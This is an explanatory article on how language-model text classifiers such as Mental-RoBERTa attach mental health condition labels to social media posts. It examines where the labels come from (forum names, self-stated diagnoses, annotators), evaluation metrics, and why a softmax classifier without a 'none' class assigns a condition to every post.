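# Inferring mental health conditions from social media posts with language-model classifiers

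## What does it mean to infer a mental health condition from a post?

Inferring mental health conditions from social media means using software to attach the name of a condition, such as depression or schizophrenia, to an online post or to the person who wrote it. The software is a text classifier, a program that takes a text as input and returns an answer from a fixed list. Each possible answer is called a class, and the condition name that the program attaches is called a condition label. Developers train the classifier by supplying many example texts with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers fit the examples. Researchers have built such classifiers for mental health since about 2013, mostly for depression, using posts first from Twitter and later from Reddit and other forums.

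No clinician meets the writer during this process. Knowing what a clinician would do helps in judging how useful the label could be.

### What a diagnosis rests on

Unlike ordinary changes of mood, a depressive episode lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, according to *Depression*, a public overview by the World Health Organization (WHO). The two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5 and WHO's ICD-11, both require at least five symptoms from a list that includes low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The clinician also has to rule out other explanations. A history of mania points to bipolar disorder, and some drugs and physical illnesses cause much the same symptoms as depression. Grief does too, which is one reason the ICD-11 guidance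 gives each main disorder a section on its "boundary with normality", as *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* explains.

A diagnosis depends on more than the number of symptoms. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians to weigh severity, previous history, the length and course of the episode, and how far it disables the person. No blood test or scan can settle the question. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, describe the gold standard as a structured or semi-structured interview by a clinician who follows an established diagnostic system. They also report two facts that complicate any yes-or-no label: people's symptoms often cross the diagnostic threshold in both directions from one week to the next, and two patients diagnosed with major depression may have no symptoms in common.

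A post is usually a few sentences written at one moment for an audience. It may mention a symptom or two, but it rarely says how long the episode has lasted. It almost never mentions a manic episode four years earlier or thyroid medication, because the writer had no reason to bring them up and nobody asked.

### Four claims behind one label

A classifier might return "depression" for this invented post: "Awake at 4 again. Haven't slept properly since Sunday and can't face work tomorrow. Depression is a thief." That label could be right in four senses: the post is about depression, it expresses a symptom of depression, the writer is depressed now, or the writer has a diagnosable depressive disorder.

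The last sentence of the post shows that it is about depression. The text alone is enough to assign that label, which would also apply to a news report or a student's essay on depression.

Deciding whether the post expresses a symptom takes some interpretation. Disturbed sleep is on the diagnostic list, and the writer seems to report it at first hand. But the words could be a lyric or a joke, and the writer could be awake at four because of a newborn rather than low mood. The last sentence might refer to a sister whose illness is keeping the writer up. The surrounding thread or a few earlier posts would often clear this up. *Feature Studies to Inform the Classification of Depressive Symptoms from Twitter Data* (Mowery and Bryan, 2017) examines classification at this level, using tweets sorted by symptom, such as depressed mood, disturbed sleep and fatigue. Word-based features accounted for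 35 points of performance for depressed mood and 43 points for disturbed sleep. This heavy reliance on vocabulary makes the symptom hard to distinguish from ordinary lost sleep, since the parent of a newborn uses much the same words.

To conclude that the writer is depressed now, we need evidence of other symptoms and of how long they have lasted. "Since Sunday" covers a week at most, but the definition requires two. A questionnaire can provide some of this evidence. The CES-D, a common screening test, asks twenty questions about the past week and gives a score from 0 to 60. However, Shani and Stade warn that such questionnaires may also pick up general distress or anxiety.

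Diagnosing a disorder requires information that the questionnaire doesn't collect. A clinician has to ask how the bad nights affect the writer's life, including whether the writer is missing work or only dreading it. The clinician also has to ask about past mania, medication, alcohol, physical illness and recent loss, and then judge whether depression explains the symptoms better than the alternatives.

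A post can show no sign of its writer's condition, too, since a person in the middle of a severe episode can post about football. In an early and influential study, *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) recruited Twitter users online, gave them the CES-D and collected three months of posts from each. They then marked all 23,984 posts by the 117 high scorers as "depression-indicative", so the labels reflected the writers' scores rather than the content of each post. One of the examples printed in the paper comes from someone who is happy to have a job again. A classifier trained on such labels learns to tell one group's posts from another's, which is different from finding posts that express depression.

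Even whether a writer counted as depressed depended on the cut-off score the researchers chose. *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013), a second study published that year by much the same team, used the same round of 1,583 questionnaires. It set the cut-off at 22 and counted 171 people as depressed. The first study had set it at 30 and had taken its comparison group only from people who scored 10 or less. Someone who scored 25 would therefore be counted as depressed in one paper and left out of the other. Neither cut-off is a mistake, because severity is a matter of degree and sorting people into classes requires a cut-off somewhere.

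### Post, user, population

Labels can describe a single post, a user, or a whole population, and the people who want them differ accordingly.

People who have to respond to posts need a label for each post. A platform deciding whether to show a helpline number has to judge the text quickly, as does a forum moderator with a long queue. *Social Media for Mental Health* (Kamarudin, Beigi and colleagues, 2025) describes research on ReachOut.com, an Australian support forum, that graded posts into four levels of severity based on signs of self-harm thoughts. A moderator can use such a grade to respond to a worrying post without first establishing that the writer has a disorder.

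A health service that wants to find people and offer them an assessment needs labels on users, not just posts. Such labels are attractive because mental health workers are scarce. PAHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) puts the global median at 13 per 100,000 people. Advertisers would also find user labels useful, since they pay to reach people. In the user-level study, De Choudhury and colleagues gathered a year of tweets from each of 476 people, about 4,500 per person. For the depressed group, they used the year before the reported onset because they wanted to predict depression as well as detect it. They imagined software that would privately give its owner a risk score and a warning.

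Research has since shifted from classifying individual posts to classifying users. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Large Language Models in Mental Health Disorder Detection* that judging depression from individual posts can be unreliable. A longer record helps establish duration, because a year of posts can show low mood lasting two weeks, which a single post can't. It helps much less with the rest of the diagnosis, because even a thousand tweets may not mention a thyroid condition that could explain the symptoms.

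Public health officials want figures for populations. In the United States they rely on telephone surveys, which are slow and reach limited numbers of people. Mark Dredze, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Healio's *Twitter used to track mental health trends* (2014) that Twitter could help officials decide where people most need counselling, for example in a town after a shooting or a tornado. The population study by De Choudhury and colleagues tried to provide such a measure. They ran their post classifier over millions of tweets and computed a daily index:

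$$\text{index}(t) = \frac{n_d(t)-\mu_d}{\sigma_d} - \frac{n_s(t)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $n_d(t)$ is the number of "depression-indicative" posts on day $t$ and $n_s(t)$ is the number of all other posts. The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from a preceding period. The index is positive on days when depression-indicative posts are further above their usual level than other posts are. Because the index is relative, it does not show how many people are depressed.

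Across US states, the index correlated at 0.51 with depression rates from the official survey, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation between states (0.51² ≈ 0.26). This is a real but modest signal, and the tweets were from 2010 while the survey was from 2008. The index also overestimated depression, more so for women than for men, which the researchers thought might reflect women's greater emotional expressiveness. More generally, they suspected that the classifier was mistaking ordinary negativity for depression. Averaging over millions of posts removes random errors but not this kind of bias.

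### Counting right and wrong answers

To measure how well a classifier works, developers hold some labelled examples back from the training data and compare the program's answers with the labels on these test data. Suppose the test data cover 1,000 users, of whom 100 are depressed, and the classifier gives these invented results:

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "depression" | 60 | 90 | 150 |
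| Classifier answers "not depressed" | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of true cases in the group, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct: 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds: 60 of 100, or 60%. Developers can usually buy more of one with less of the other, since a classifier that hands out the label more freely will find more cases and raise more false alarms. They therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

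$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 + 0.6} = 0.48$$

Precision also depends on prevalence, and it falls when the same classifier goes to work on a group with fewer true cases.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the figure most likely to mislead. In the table it is 87%, but a program that always answered "not depressed" would reach 90%. De Choudhury and colleagues report this comparison in their user-level study. In their sample, 36% of people were depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would have been 64% accurate. Their best classifier was about 72% accurate. Its precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.63, so it missed more than a third of the depressed users.

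How developers split the data can also affect a classifier's score. In the population study, De Choudhury and colleagues reported a precision of 0.82 for posts, but they describe splitting the data at random and mention no step to keep each person's posts together. One person's tweets could therefore appear in both the training and test data. Since the features included the author's follower count and posting habits, part of that score may come from matching authors rather than detecting depression.

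All these measures compare the classifier's output with the labels, whatever the labels are based on. Many later datasets use proxy labels based on behaviour such as joining a depression forum, so high precision on them means that the classifier agrees well with the proxy.

### From word counts to language models

The 2013 studies relied largely on counting. De Choudhury's team used LIWC, a dictionary program that counts words in categories such as negative emotion and personal pronouns, added measures of posting time and social contacts, and passed the numbers to a standard statistical classifier. *Identifying Depression on Twitter* (2016) used a "bag of words", which records the words in a text but not their order. Its input had 846,496 dimensions, its labels came from people who had said publicly that they had depression, and its accuracy was 86%. A bag of words cannot distinguish "I am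 not depressed, my sister is" from "my sister is not depressed, I am". Pretrained encoders are language models that have learned from large amounts of unlabelled text to turn text into numbers, and they can in principle distinguish the two because they take the surrounding words into account. BERT and RoBERTa are general-purpose encoders; MentalBERT and Mental-RoBERTa, which were trained further on mental health forums, followed in 2021. With a large language model such as GPT, anyone can now ask for a condition label by describing the labels in a prompt, without training a classifier or providing labelled examples. A 2025 survey by Ge and colleagues found that most researchers still used such models for supporting tasks, such as annotating training data, and used other models for the classification.

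## How is a Mental-RoBERTa classifier built, and where do its labels come from?

Mental-RoBERTa is a pretrained encoder and cannot assign condition labels by itself. To build a classifier, a developer has to add a final layer and train it on labelled posts. The encoder does not come with a fixed list of conditions, so two classifiers built on it can have different sets of labels. Even when both include "depression", that label may be based on different evidence.

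### Learning from hidden words

RoBERTa, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019, learned from a fill-in-the-gap exercise. The training program splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hides about 15% of them. For each gap the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program then adjusts the model so that the true token becomes more probable. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $w_i$ the true token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ the passage with its gaps, training minimises this loss:

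$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(w_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Suppose the program hides "slept" in "I haven't slept properly since Sunday". A model that gives "slept" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The hidden words are the right answers, so nobody has to label the text, and such models can learn from many millions of sentences.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *MentalBERT*, started from RoBERTa's released weights and continued its training on posts from Reddit, a site divided into topic forums called subreddits. Starting from these weights saved computing time and kept what the model had already learned about English. The team collected 13,671,785 sentences from r/depression, r/SuicideWatch, r/Anxiety, r/bipolar, r/mentalillness, r/mentalhealth and r/offmychest, a general forum for venting. Training ran for 624,000 iterations on four Nvidia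 V100 processors and took about eight days. Each processor handled 16 passages per iteration, so training covered about 40 million passages, or roughly three rounds of the corpus if each passage was one sentence. The team made MentalBERT from BERT in the same way.

This training did not use information about which forum a sentence came from. It changed only how likely the model considers different words. After "my psychiatrist put me on", for instance, Mental-RoBERTa should assign a drug name a higher probability than plain RoBERTa would. Developers download the encoder from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, where its page, *mental-roberta-base*, is tagged "Fill-Mask", the label for models that predict hidden words. Users have to log in before downloading the sister model, MentalBERT. Its Hugging Face page, *mental bert base uncased*, gives the reason as "worrying mask predictions", meaning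 the words the model may put into a gap.

### Fine-tuning adds the labels

To get from hidden words to conditions, a developer fine-tunes the encoder. Mental-RoBERTa represents each token as 768 numbers that depend on the whole passage. Ji and colleagues took the 768 numbers for a special marker that stands for the passage as a whole, here called $h$, and passed them through a small added network:

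$$z = W_2 \tanh(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The result $z$ contains one raw score, or logit, for each class, and another function, usually softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ start out random, so the scores are meaningless at first. The training algorithm compares the output for each post with the post's label and adjusts both the new layers and the encoder. Ji and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to 0.00003 for the new layers and 0.00001 for the encoder, so the encoder would change more slowly.

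Everything the classifier associates with a condition's name comes from this step. If a developer swapped the names "anxiety" and "bipolar" throughout the labelled data and trained the classifier the same way, it would swap them too, with the same confidence and test score.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned both RoBERTa and Mental-RoBERTa on eight datasets. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| Dataset | What the classifier has to tell apart | RoBERTa | Mental-RoBERTa | Change |
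|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLPsych15 | Users with and without depression | 66.07 | 69.71 | +3.64 |
| Dreaddit | Stressed and unstressed posts | 80.56 | 81.76 | +1.20 |
| eRisk18 | Users with and without depression | 92.25 | 93.38 | +1.13 |
| SAD | Kinds of everyday stress | 67.53 | 68.44 | +0.91 |
| T-SID | Suicidal and other tweets | 88.76 | 89.01 | +0.25 |
| SWMH | Five subreddits | 72.03 | 72.16 | +0.13 |
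| Depression_Reddit | Depression and other posts | 95.11 | 94.23 | −0.88 |
| UMD | Three levels of suicide risk | 60.26 | 58.58 | −1.68 |

The extra pretraining helped on six datasets and hurt on two. Most of the differences are small, and the team reported only one score for each model, with no range from repeated runs. The largest gain is on a test set of 300 examples, where each additional correct answer raises accuracy by a third of a percentage point.

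The two models practically tie on SWMH, which has by far the largest test set, at 10,883 posts. This is a little surprising, because Mental-RoBERTa was pretrained on seven subreddits that include all five of SWMH's, and Ji and colleagues describe no step that kept SWMH's test posts out of the pretraining text. If familiarity with a forum's language were a great advantage, it should have shown up on SWMH.

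The choice of dataset matters much more than the choice between these encoders. Mental-RoBERTa's scores range from 58.58 to 94.23, depending on the categories it must distinguish and how the examples were labelled. Ji and colleagues intended the models for non-clinical use, such as helping social workers find people who may need early support, and wrote that "the model predictions are not psychiatric diagnoses".

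### The forum's name as a label

The easiest label to collect is the name of the forum where a post appeared. A developer can download posts from r/depression and r/Anxiety, label them "depression" and "anxiety", and have tens of thousands of examples without anyone reading them. This is a proxy label because it records where somebody posted rather than whether they have the condition. *Suicidal Ideation and Mental Disorder Detection with Attentive Relation Networks* (2020) introduced SWMH, a dataset of 54,412 posts labeled this way: 18,746 from r/depression, 10,182 from r/SuicideWatch, 9,555 from r/Anxiety, 8,284 from r/offmychest and 7,645 from r/bipolar.

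People post in these forums for different reasons. The paper that introduced SWMH describes them discussing "their own or their relative's mental disorders" and looking for advice. A father's question about his daughter's lithium therefore gets the label "bipolar", and so does a post by someone who has read a list of symptoms and wonders whether they fit. Other posters are established members of the forum who diagnosed themselves. A person with both anxiety and depression has to pick one forum for each post, so the label records only one of the two conditions. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a study of anxiety detection on SWMH, treats the labels as a proxy for anxiety-related language. This is a fair reading, and it is close to the weakest of the four ways to interpret a label, which is that the post is about the condition.

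Few researchers have checked how often forum posts fit the forum's name. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) reports one such check, on users' first posts in r/SuicideWatch. It found that 84% of these posts explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute personal crisis, so the forum's name was a poor description of about one in six. The share of posts that fit may well be lower in other forums, because r/SuicideWatch's guidelines encourage people to describe their own experiences.

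According to the same study, moderators of r/depression, r/anxiety and r/offmychest filter out explicit suicidal disclosures, so people take them to r/SuicideWatch. A classifier that learns to separate r/depression from r/SuicideWatch is therefore partly learning what moderators allow. Someone who is both depressed and suicidal may post in either forum, depending on how openly they want to write about suicide.

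The results on SWMH fit this explanation. In *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling*, Sekaran, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on top of Mental-RoBERTa. It mislabeled more than 540 test posts from r/depression as "SuicideWatch" and more than 540 from r/SuicideWatch as "depression". Of the 1,687 test posts from r/offmychest, it labeled 1,026 correctly and over 420 as "depression".

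Those 420 posts are hard to interpret. Venting is not a condition, and some of the writers may have been describing depression, in which case the classifier labeled the post's content correctly but named the wrong forum. All 420 still count as errors in the score. Further training cannot resolve this, because the forum's name is the only thing to check the classifier's answer against.

Sekaran and colleagues tried to reduce the noise in SWMH's labels, but they did not change the condition labels. Their classifier predicted each post's condition, emotion, sentiment and topic. The condition label was the name of the post's subreddit, which the team treated as ground truth, and other models had generated the remaining three labels. The team picked up to 3,000 posts at a time on which the classifier was unsure about emotion or topic, had further models propose new labels for these, and accepted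 a proposal when the model's confidence was at least 0.7.

Accuracy on conditions rose from 0.6965 to 0.6974, about ten more correct answers among 10,883. A simpler version without topics gained more, from 0.6970 to 0.7058. When the team changed the main version's confidence threshold to 0.6 or 0.8, accuracy on conditions ended slightly below its starting value. Cleaner information about emotion and topic may help a little, but it cannot correct the condition label on the father's post about his daughter. Sekaran and colleagues suggest having clinicians check the most uncertain posts in future, which would better address this problem if they also checked the condition labels.

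### Stated diagnoses

Another common method is to search for users who state a diagnosis, in phrases such as "I was diagnosed with bipolar disorder", and label them with that condition. Georgetown University's *Self-Reported Mental Health Diagnoses (SMHD) dataset* contains users who claim one or more of nine diagnoses, matched with control users. The researchers removed the diagnosed users' posts in mental health subreddits, along with any that contained a keyword related to a mental health condition. The labels in such a dataset describe the user, and a classifier has to find differences in how diagnosed people write about other subjects, such as cooking or football. *Detection of Mental Health from Reddit via Deep Contextualized Representations* (Jiang, Levitan and colleagues, 2020) likewise compared users who had any of eight disorders with a control group.

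A stated diagnosis is better evidence about the writer than a visit to a forum, because the writer claims the condition. But such statements are hard to find automatically. For *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit broadly and downloaded the posting histories of 83,140 people. Among those with at least 20 posts, they found 12,724 posts that contained both a first-person diagnosis phrase and the name of a condition. Only 4,679 of these (37%) still counted as disclosures under stricter rules, which excluded denials, expressions of uncertainty, descriptions of symptoms alone, and diagnoses that the writer was quoting or passing on from someone else. A dataset built with only the phrase search could therefore consist mostly of posts that fail the stricter rules.

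People with several conditions were an even bigger problem. After restricting the data to eight common conditions and to people with enough earlier posts, Ma and colleagues had 1,881 people. They dropped 977 of them, just over half, because their disclosures named more than one of the eight conditions, and another 39 because their disclosures expressed uncertainty. A further 126 had no post that met every rule, which left 739. These exclusions were reasonable for comparing conditions, but someone training a classifier has to either keep people with several diagnoses and accept overlapping labels, or remove them and train on a minority of unusually clear-cut cases.

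The strict rules also don't establish whether the statement is true. They accept "I have" as well as "I was diagnosed with", so a confident self-diagnosis passes. Ma and colleagues didn't check medical records, and they describe their labels as textual disclosures, whatever the author's clinical status. The date of a disclosure also doesn't show when the condition began. Months before the disclosure, people's posts already contained language about difficulties typical of the condition, and this language was still there in the year after it.

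Such language was also rare. For depression, Ma and colleagues searched for phrases describing five kinds of difficulty, including low mood and self-devaluation. In the month before disclosure, the average post contained phrases from 2.8% of the five categories, so at most about 14% of posts, averaged across users, contained any of the phrases (0.028 × 5 = 0.14). The phrase lists missed many expressions that human readers recognised, so the true share is higher. Still, a developer who labels every post by these users "depression" will probably label many that show no sign of it.

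### Labels from readers

A developer can also pay people to read and label the posts, instead of relying on what users did. Crowd annotation uses lay readers, often hired through an online marketplace, who follow short written instructions. Their labels record an outsider's impression of a post. A reader can notice that a post is about the writer's sister or only asks a question, which avoids many of the errors that come from labeling posts by forum name. The labels then depend heavily on the instructions.

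*A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) shows how short labeling criteria can be. Two coders each read 37,821 Reddit posts and labeled them suicidal or non-suicidal. They marked a post as suicidal if it contained an overt intention, discussion of past attempts or concrete planning. They marked it as non-suicidal if it discussed public matters, such as a celebrity's suicide, or was casual conversation that did not mention suicidal thoughts. Many posts fit neither description clearly. For example, a woman might write that she would be glad not to wake up tomorrow, which states no intention or plan but isn't casual conversation. A man might describe his brother's attempt last year, which is a past attempt but not his own. The coders had to choose a label for posts like these, and their choices serve as the correct answers for any classifier trained on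 the data.

Psychologists should be better at judging symptoms. For *MentalMARBERT* (2026), an Arabic-language project, four experts in psychology and mental health labelled tweets as depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or "None", a no-condition class for text that shows no sign of any of these conditions. In one tweet labelled "depression", the writer no longer feels like doing anything and finds that even things they used to like have become a burden. An expert will recognise loss of interest here, but one tweet doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis.

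The team measured how closely the experts agreed. High agreement shows that trained readers interpret the tweets in the same way, but they could all be wrong about the writers because they are all missing the same information. Each tweet also received only one label, so an expert who saw signs of both anxiety and depression had to choose between them.

Having people read posts is slow and expensive, so some developers use other models to label them. *MentalHelp* used three models to label 14 million items from Reddit. A classifier trained on these labels learns to imitate the three models, including any mistakes they share.

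### Kim and colleagues' seven forums

Forum names are still attractive as labels because nobody has to label the posts by hand. An influential study, *A deep learning model for detecting mental illness from user content* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020), used them to train classifiers. The researchers collected 633,385 posts that 248,537 people had written in seven subreddits during 2017 and 2018. Cleaning left 488,472 posts, although the counts for the separate subreddits add up to three fewer. They trained a classifier for each subreddit except r/mentalhealth. The scores below are percentages for their better type of model, a convolutional neural network, which is an older and simpler design than RoBERTa.

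| Forum | Posts | Share of all posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/depression | 258,496 | 52.9 | 89.10 | 71.75 | 79.49 |
| r/Anxiety | 86,243 | 17.7 | 87.54 | 41.44 | 56.25 |
| r/bipolar | 41,493 | 8.5 | 87.22 | 38.02 | 52.95 |
| r/mentalhealth | 39,373 | 8.1 | – | – | – |
| r/BPD (borderline personality disorder) | 38,216 | 7.8 | 91.84 | 32.69 | 48.21 |
| r/schizophrenia | 17,506 | 3.6 | 81.16 | 24.87 | 38.07 |
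| r/autism | 7,142 | 1.5 | 48.08 | 49.39 | 48.73 |

Kim and colleagues assumed that a person with a particular problem writes in the forum for that problem. But the forum descriptions they reprint show that the forums are also open to other people. r/Anxiety is for "sufferers and loved ones", and r/BPD welcomes relatives, friends and anyone who wants to learn about the disorder. The moderators of r/schizophrenia ask members not to diagnose themselves, which suggests that some had been doing so.

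Each of the six binary classifiers produces a single logit, which a sigmoid function converts to a number between 0 and 1. For the depression classifier, the positive examples were posts by people who had written only in r/depression, and the negative examples came from the other mental health forums. "Non-depression" therefore means roughly "posted about anxiety, bipolar disorder or autism instead". The training data contained no posts from forums unrelated to mental health, so the classifier was not trained to distinguish a depressed person's post from an ordinary one.

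The team excluded from the training data anyone who had posted in several of the forums, because they expected these people to add noise. They acknowledge that their models could not accurately measure whether someone has more than one condition. Ma and colleagues lost more than half of the authors in their dataset to the same problem, so it is unlikely to be minor.

Kim and colleagues removed further information when they prepared the text. They reduced words to their stems and deleted very common ones with NLTK, a standard language toolkit. Its usual English list of words to delete includes "I", "my", "she" and "not". If they used that list, "I am not depressed, my sister is" becomes "depress sister", and the text no longer shows whose depression it is. Mental-RoBERTa keeps these words, but a classifier built on it would still need labels that distinguish the writer's depression from someone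 else's. In r/depression, the sentence gets the label "depression" whoever is ill.

The classifiers for the smaller forums were weak despite their high accuracy. The schizophrenia classifier was 94.33% accurate but found only a quarter of the posts from r/schizophrenia. Its precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 7% of the test posts came from that forum, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 93% of the time. The autism classifier was 96.96% accurate, and by the same calculation, always answering "no" would have done equally well. Kim and colleagues blame the imbalance between forums and expect more data to help. They had already tried to compensate with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class. They did not test the classifiers on an independent dataset.

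### A public model with seven labels

The user rabiaqayyum trained a classifier with what appear to be the same classes, using AutoTrain, a tool that automates fine-tuning. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, where rabiaqayyum published it as "autotrain-mental-health-analysis-752423172". Husnic, Cobeli and Yadav (2025) applied it to comments from r/unitedkingdom in *Mental Health Self-Disclosure on Social Media throughout the Pandemic Period*, and they list its seven labels as depression, anxiety, BPD, bipolar, mentalhealth, autism and schizophrenia.

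The model's card, the page where its developer is supposed to document it, is Hugging Face's *Model Trained Using AutoTrain*. It lists an accuracy of 0.805 and a macro F1 of 0.725. Macro F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, is 0.797, and the gap suggests that the classifier does worse on the rarer conditions. The card has no scores for individual classes, so a user who gets the answer "schizophrenia" cannot look up how often that answer is right. It also doesn't describe the training posts, who labelled them or what the labels mean.

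The Hugging Face repository for *autotrain-mental-health-analysis-752423172* lists the training data as another upload by the same user, again without a description. Someone has opened a thread called "Dataset used" on the model's discussion page. Husnic and colleagues call the model an adaptation of Mental-RoBERTa, but the repository shows only that it is a RoBERTa-type model. Its weights take up 499 megabytes. At four bytes per weight, that is about 125 million weights, the usual size of the base version of RoBERTa. Mental-RoBERTa has the same architecture, so the size is consistent with either.

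The seven labels match Kim and colleagues' seven forums exactly. This would be a strange list to arrive at independently, since it includes autism, omits post-traumatic stress disorder, and places "mentalhealth" alongside the names of conditions. Another developer could have obtained Kim and colleagues' dataset, which is available on request for research, or read the 2020 paper and downloaded new posts from the same public forums. The repository's configuration file doesn't show where the training posts came from, because files of this type describe the model's architecture and list its class names, not its data sources. The labels are probably forum names, from Kim and colleagues' data or a similar collection.

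If so, two of the seven labels need particular care. A post labelled "mentalhealth" resembles the posts in r/mentalhealth, a forum where people discuss and vent about mental health and illness. Kim and colleagues expected people to turn to this forum early on, before they knew what was wrong with them. Many of its writers may be unwell, so the label does not mean that a post shows no condition. Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition that is present from early childhood and does not come and go as a depressive episode does, so a rise in posts labelled "autism" from one week to the next cannot mean that more people have become autistic.

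The card ends with sample code that runs the model on the text "I love AutoTrain", which fits none of the seven labels.

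## Why does a classifier with no "no condition" class find a condition in every post?

A classifier with only those seven labels must give one of them to every text, even one that has nothing to do with health, such as "I love AutoTrain". This forced choice has two causes. The final calculation has no way to return "none of these", and the training data contained no posts for which that would have been the right answer. A developer who removes only one of these causes can still end up with a classifier that assigns a condition to nearly every post.

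### Softmax always adds up to 100%

Softmax calculates the probability of each class $k$ from the logits $z$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $K$ is the list of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. The table shows invented logits for two posts.

| Class | Logit, post A | Probability, post A | Logit, post B | Probability, post B |
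|---|---|---|---|---|
| depression | 2.0 | 51.0% | −8.0 | 51.0% |
| anxiety | 1.0 | 18.8% | −9.0 | 18.8% |
| mentalhealth | 0.5 | 11.4% | −9.5 | 11.4% |
| bipolar | 0.0 | 6.9% | −10.0 | 6.9% |
| BPD | 0.0 | 6.9% | −10.0 | 6.9% |
| schizophrenia | −1.0 | 2.5% | −11.0 | 2.5% |
| autism | −1.0 | 2.5% | −11.0 | 2.5% |

The logits for post B are all 10 lower than those for post A, but the probabilities are identical. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If post B is about gardening and no condition fits it, the probabilities won't show this.

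The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not give the overall level of the logits any particular meaning. A developer therefore can't rely on a low level as a sign that no class fits. Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) tested a score based on this level in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*. They fine-tuned BERT to sort research abstracts into 132 subjects, then mixed in abstracts from 44 subjects it had never seen. Accuracy across known and unknown subjects was 0.17 with that score and 0.32 with the largest softmax probability, which is still poor. Having so many subjects made the task harder, and in a preliminary run with only eight categories BERT reached 0.75.

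The developer labels each post with the class that has the largest probability. Barring an exact tie, there is always such a class, and with seven classes it needs only slightly more than a seventh of the total, or 14.3%. Softmax does not change the order of the classes, so picking the largest logit would give the same label. If another formula replaced softmax, every post would still get a condition as long as the developer picked the top item from a list of conditions.

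### What the 51% means

It is natural to read "depression, 51%" as an even chance that the post shows depression. But the output estimates something narrower. Training adjusts the network to make $-\log p$ of the correct label as small as possible, and on average this loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each label goes with such a text in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, accordingly describe the softmax output as an estimate of the probability of each class given the input. Since every training post carries a label from the list, the estimate also takes for granted that one of the listed conditions applies:

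$$P(k \mid x, K) = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\sum_{j \in K} P(j \mid x)}$$

On the right, $P(k \mid x)$ is the probability that condition $k$ applies to text $x$ when "none" is also a possible answer. The formula assumes that at most one condition applies. Two more invented posts illustrate its effect.

| | Post C, with "none" | Post C, without | Post D, with "none" | Post D, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
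| depression | 2% | 57% | 40% | 57% |
| anxiety | 1% | 29% | 20% | 29% |
| the other five together | 0.5% | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| none | 96.5% | – | 30% | – |

Post C almost certainly shows no condition. Removing "none" leaves a total of 0.035 for the conditions, so depression's 0.02 becomes 0.02 / 0.035, or 57%. Depression is twenty times as probable in post D, but the output is the same. If the logits were the logarithms of the true probabilities, all seven conditions' logits would be higher for post D by ln 20, or about 3.0, and softmax cancels a constant added to every logit.

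When the labels are forum names, the 57% is even less a measure of health. It estimates the probability that the post came from r/depression, assuming it came from one of the seven forums. That assumption is false for a comment on a football site.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that classifiers learn whatever features separate their training classes. A program trained to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence if the airplane happens to have one of those features, even though it looks nothing like a dog overall. Similarly, the word "lithium" helps to separate r/bipolar from r/depression. Training only on mental health forums does not require a classifier to distinguish lithium tablets from lithium batteries, so it could label a complaint about a phone's battery "bipolar". The encoder may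 well represent the two uses of the word differently, but fine-tuning did not reward the classifier for using that difference.

### The label for an uninformative post

Suppose the post is "Anyone know what time the shop shuts?", which gives no clue to any of the seven classes. An ideal classifier would then give each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. When the text doesn't help, the classifier can do no better than return the same probabilities every time, and the class shares give the lowest average loss.

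With Kim and colleagues' post counts, those shares are about 53% for depression, 18% for anxiety and 1.5% for autism. A classifier that returns these shares for every post has an average loss of 1.44, compared with 1.95 for one that gives each of the seven classes an equal probability. Depression always has the largest share, so the classifier labels all uninformative posts "depression", not just 53% of them. If the developer had collected more posts from r/Anxiety than from r/depression, the same posts would all be labeled "anxiety".

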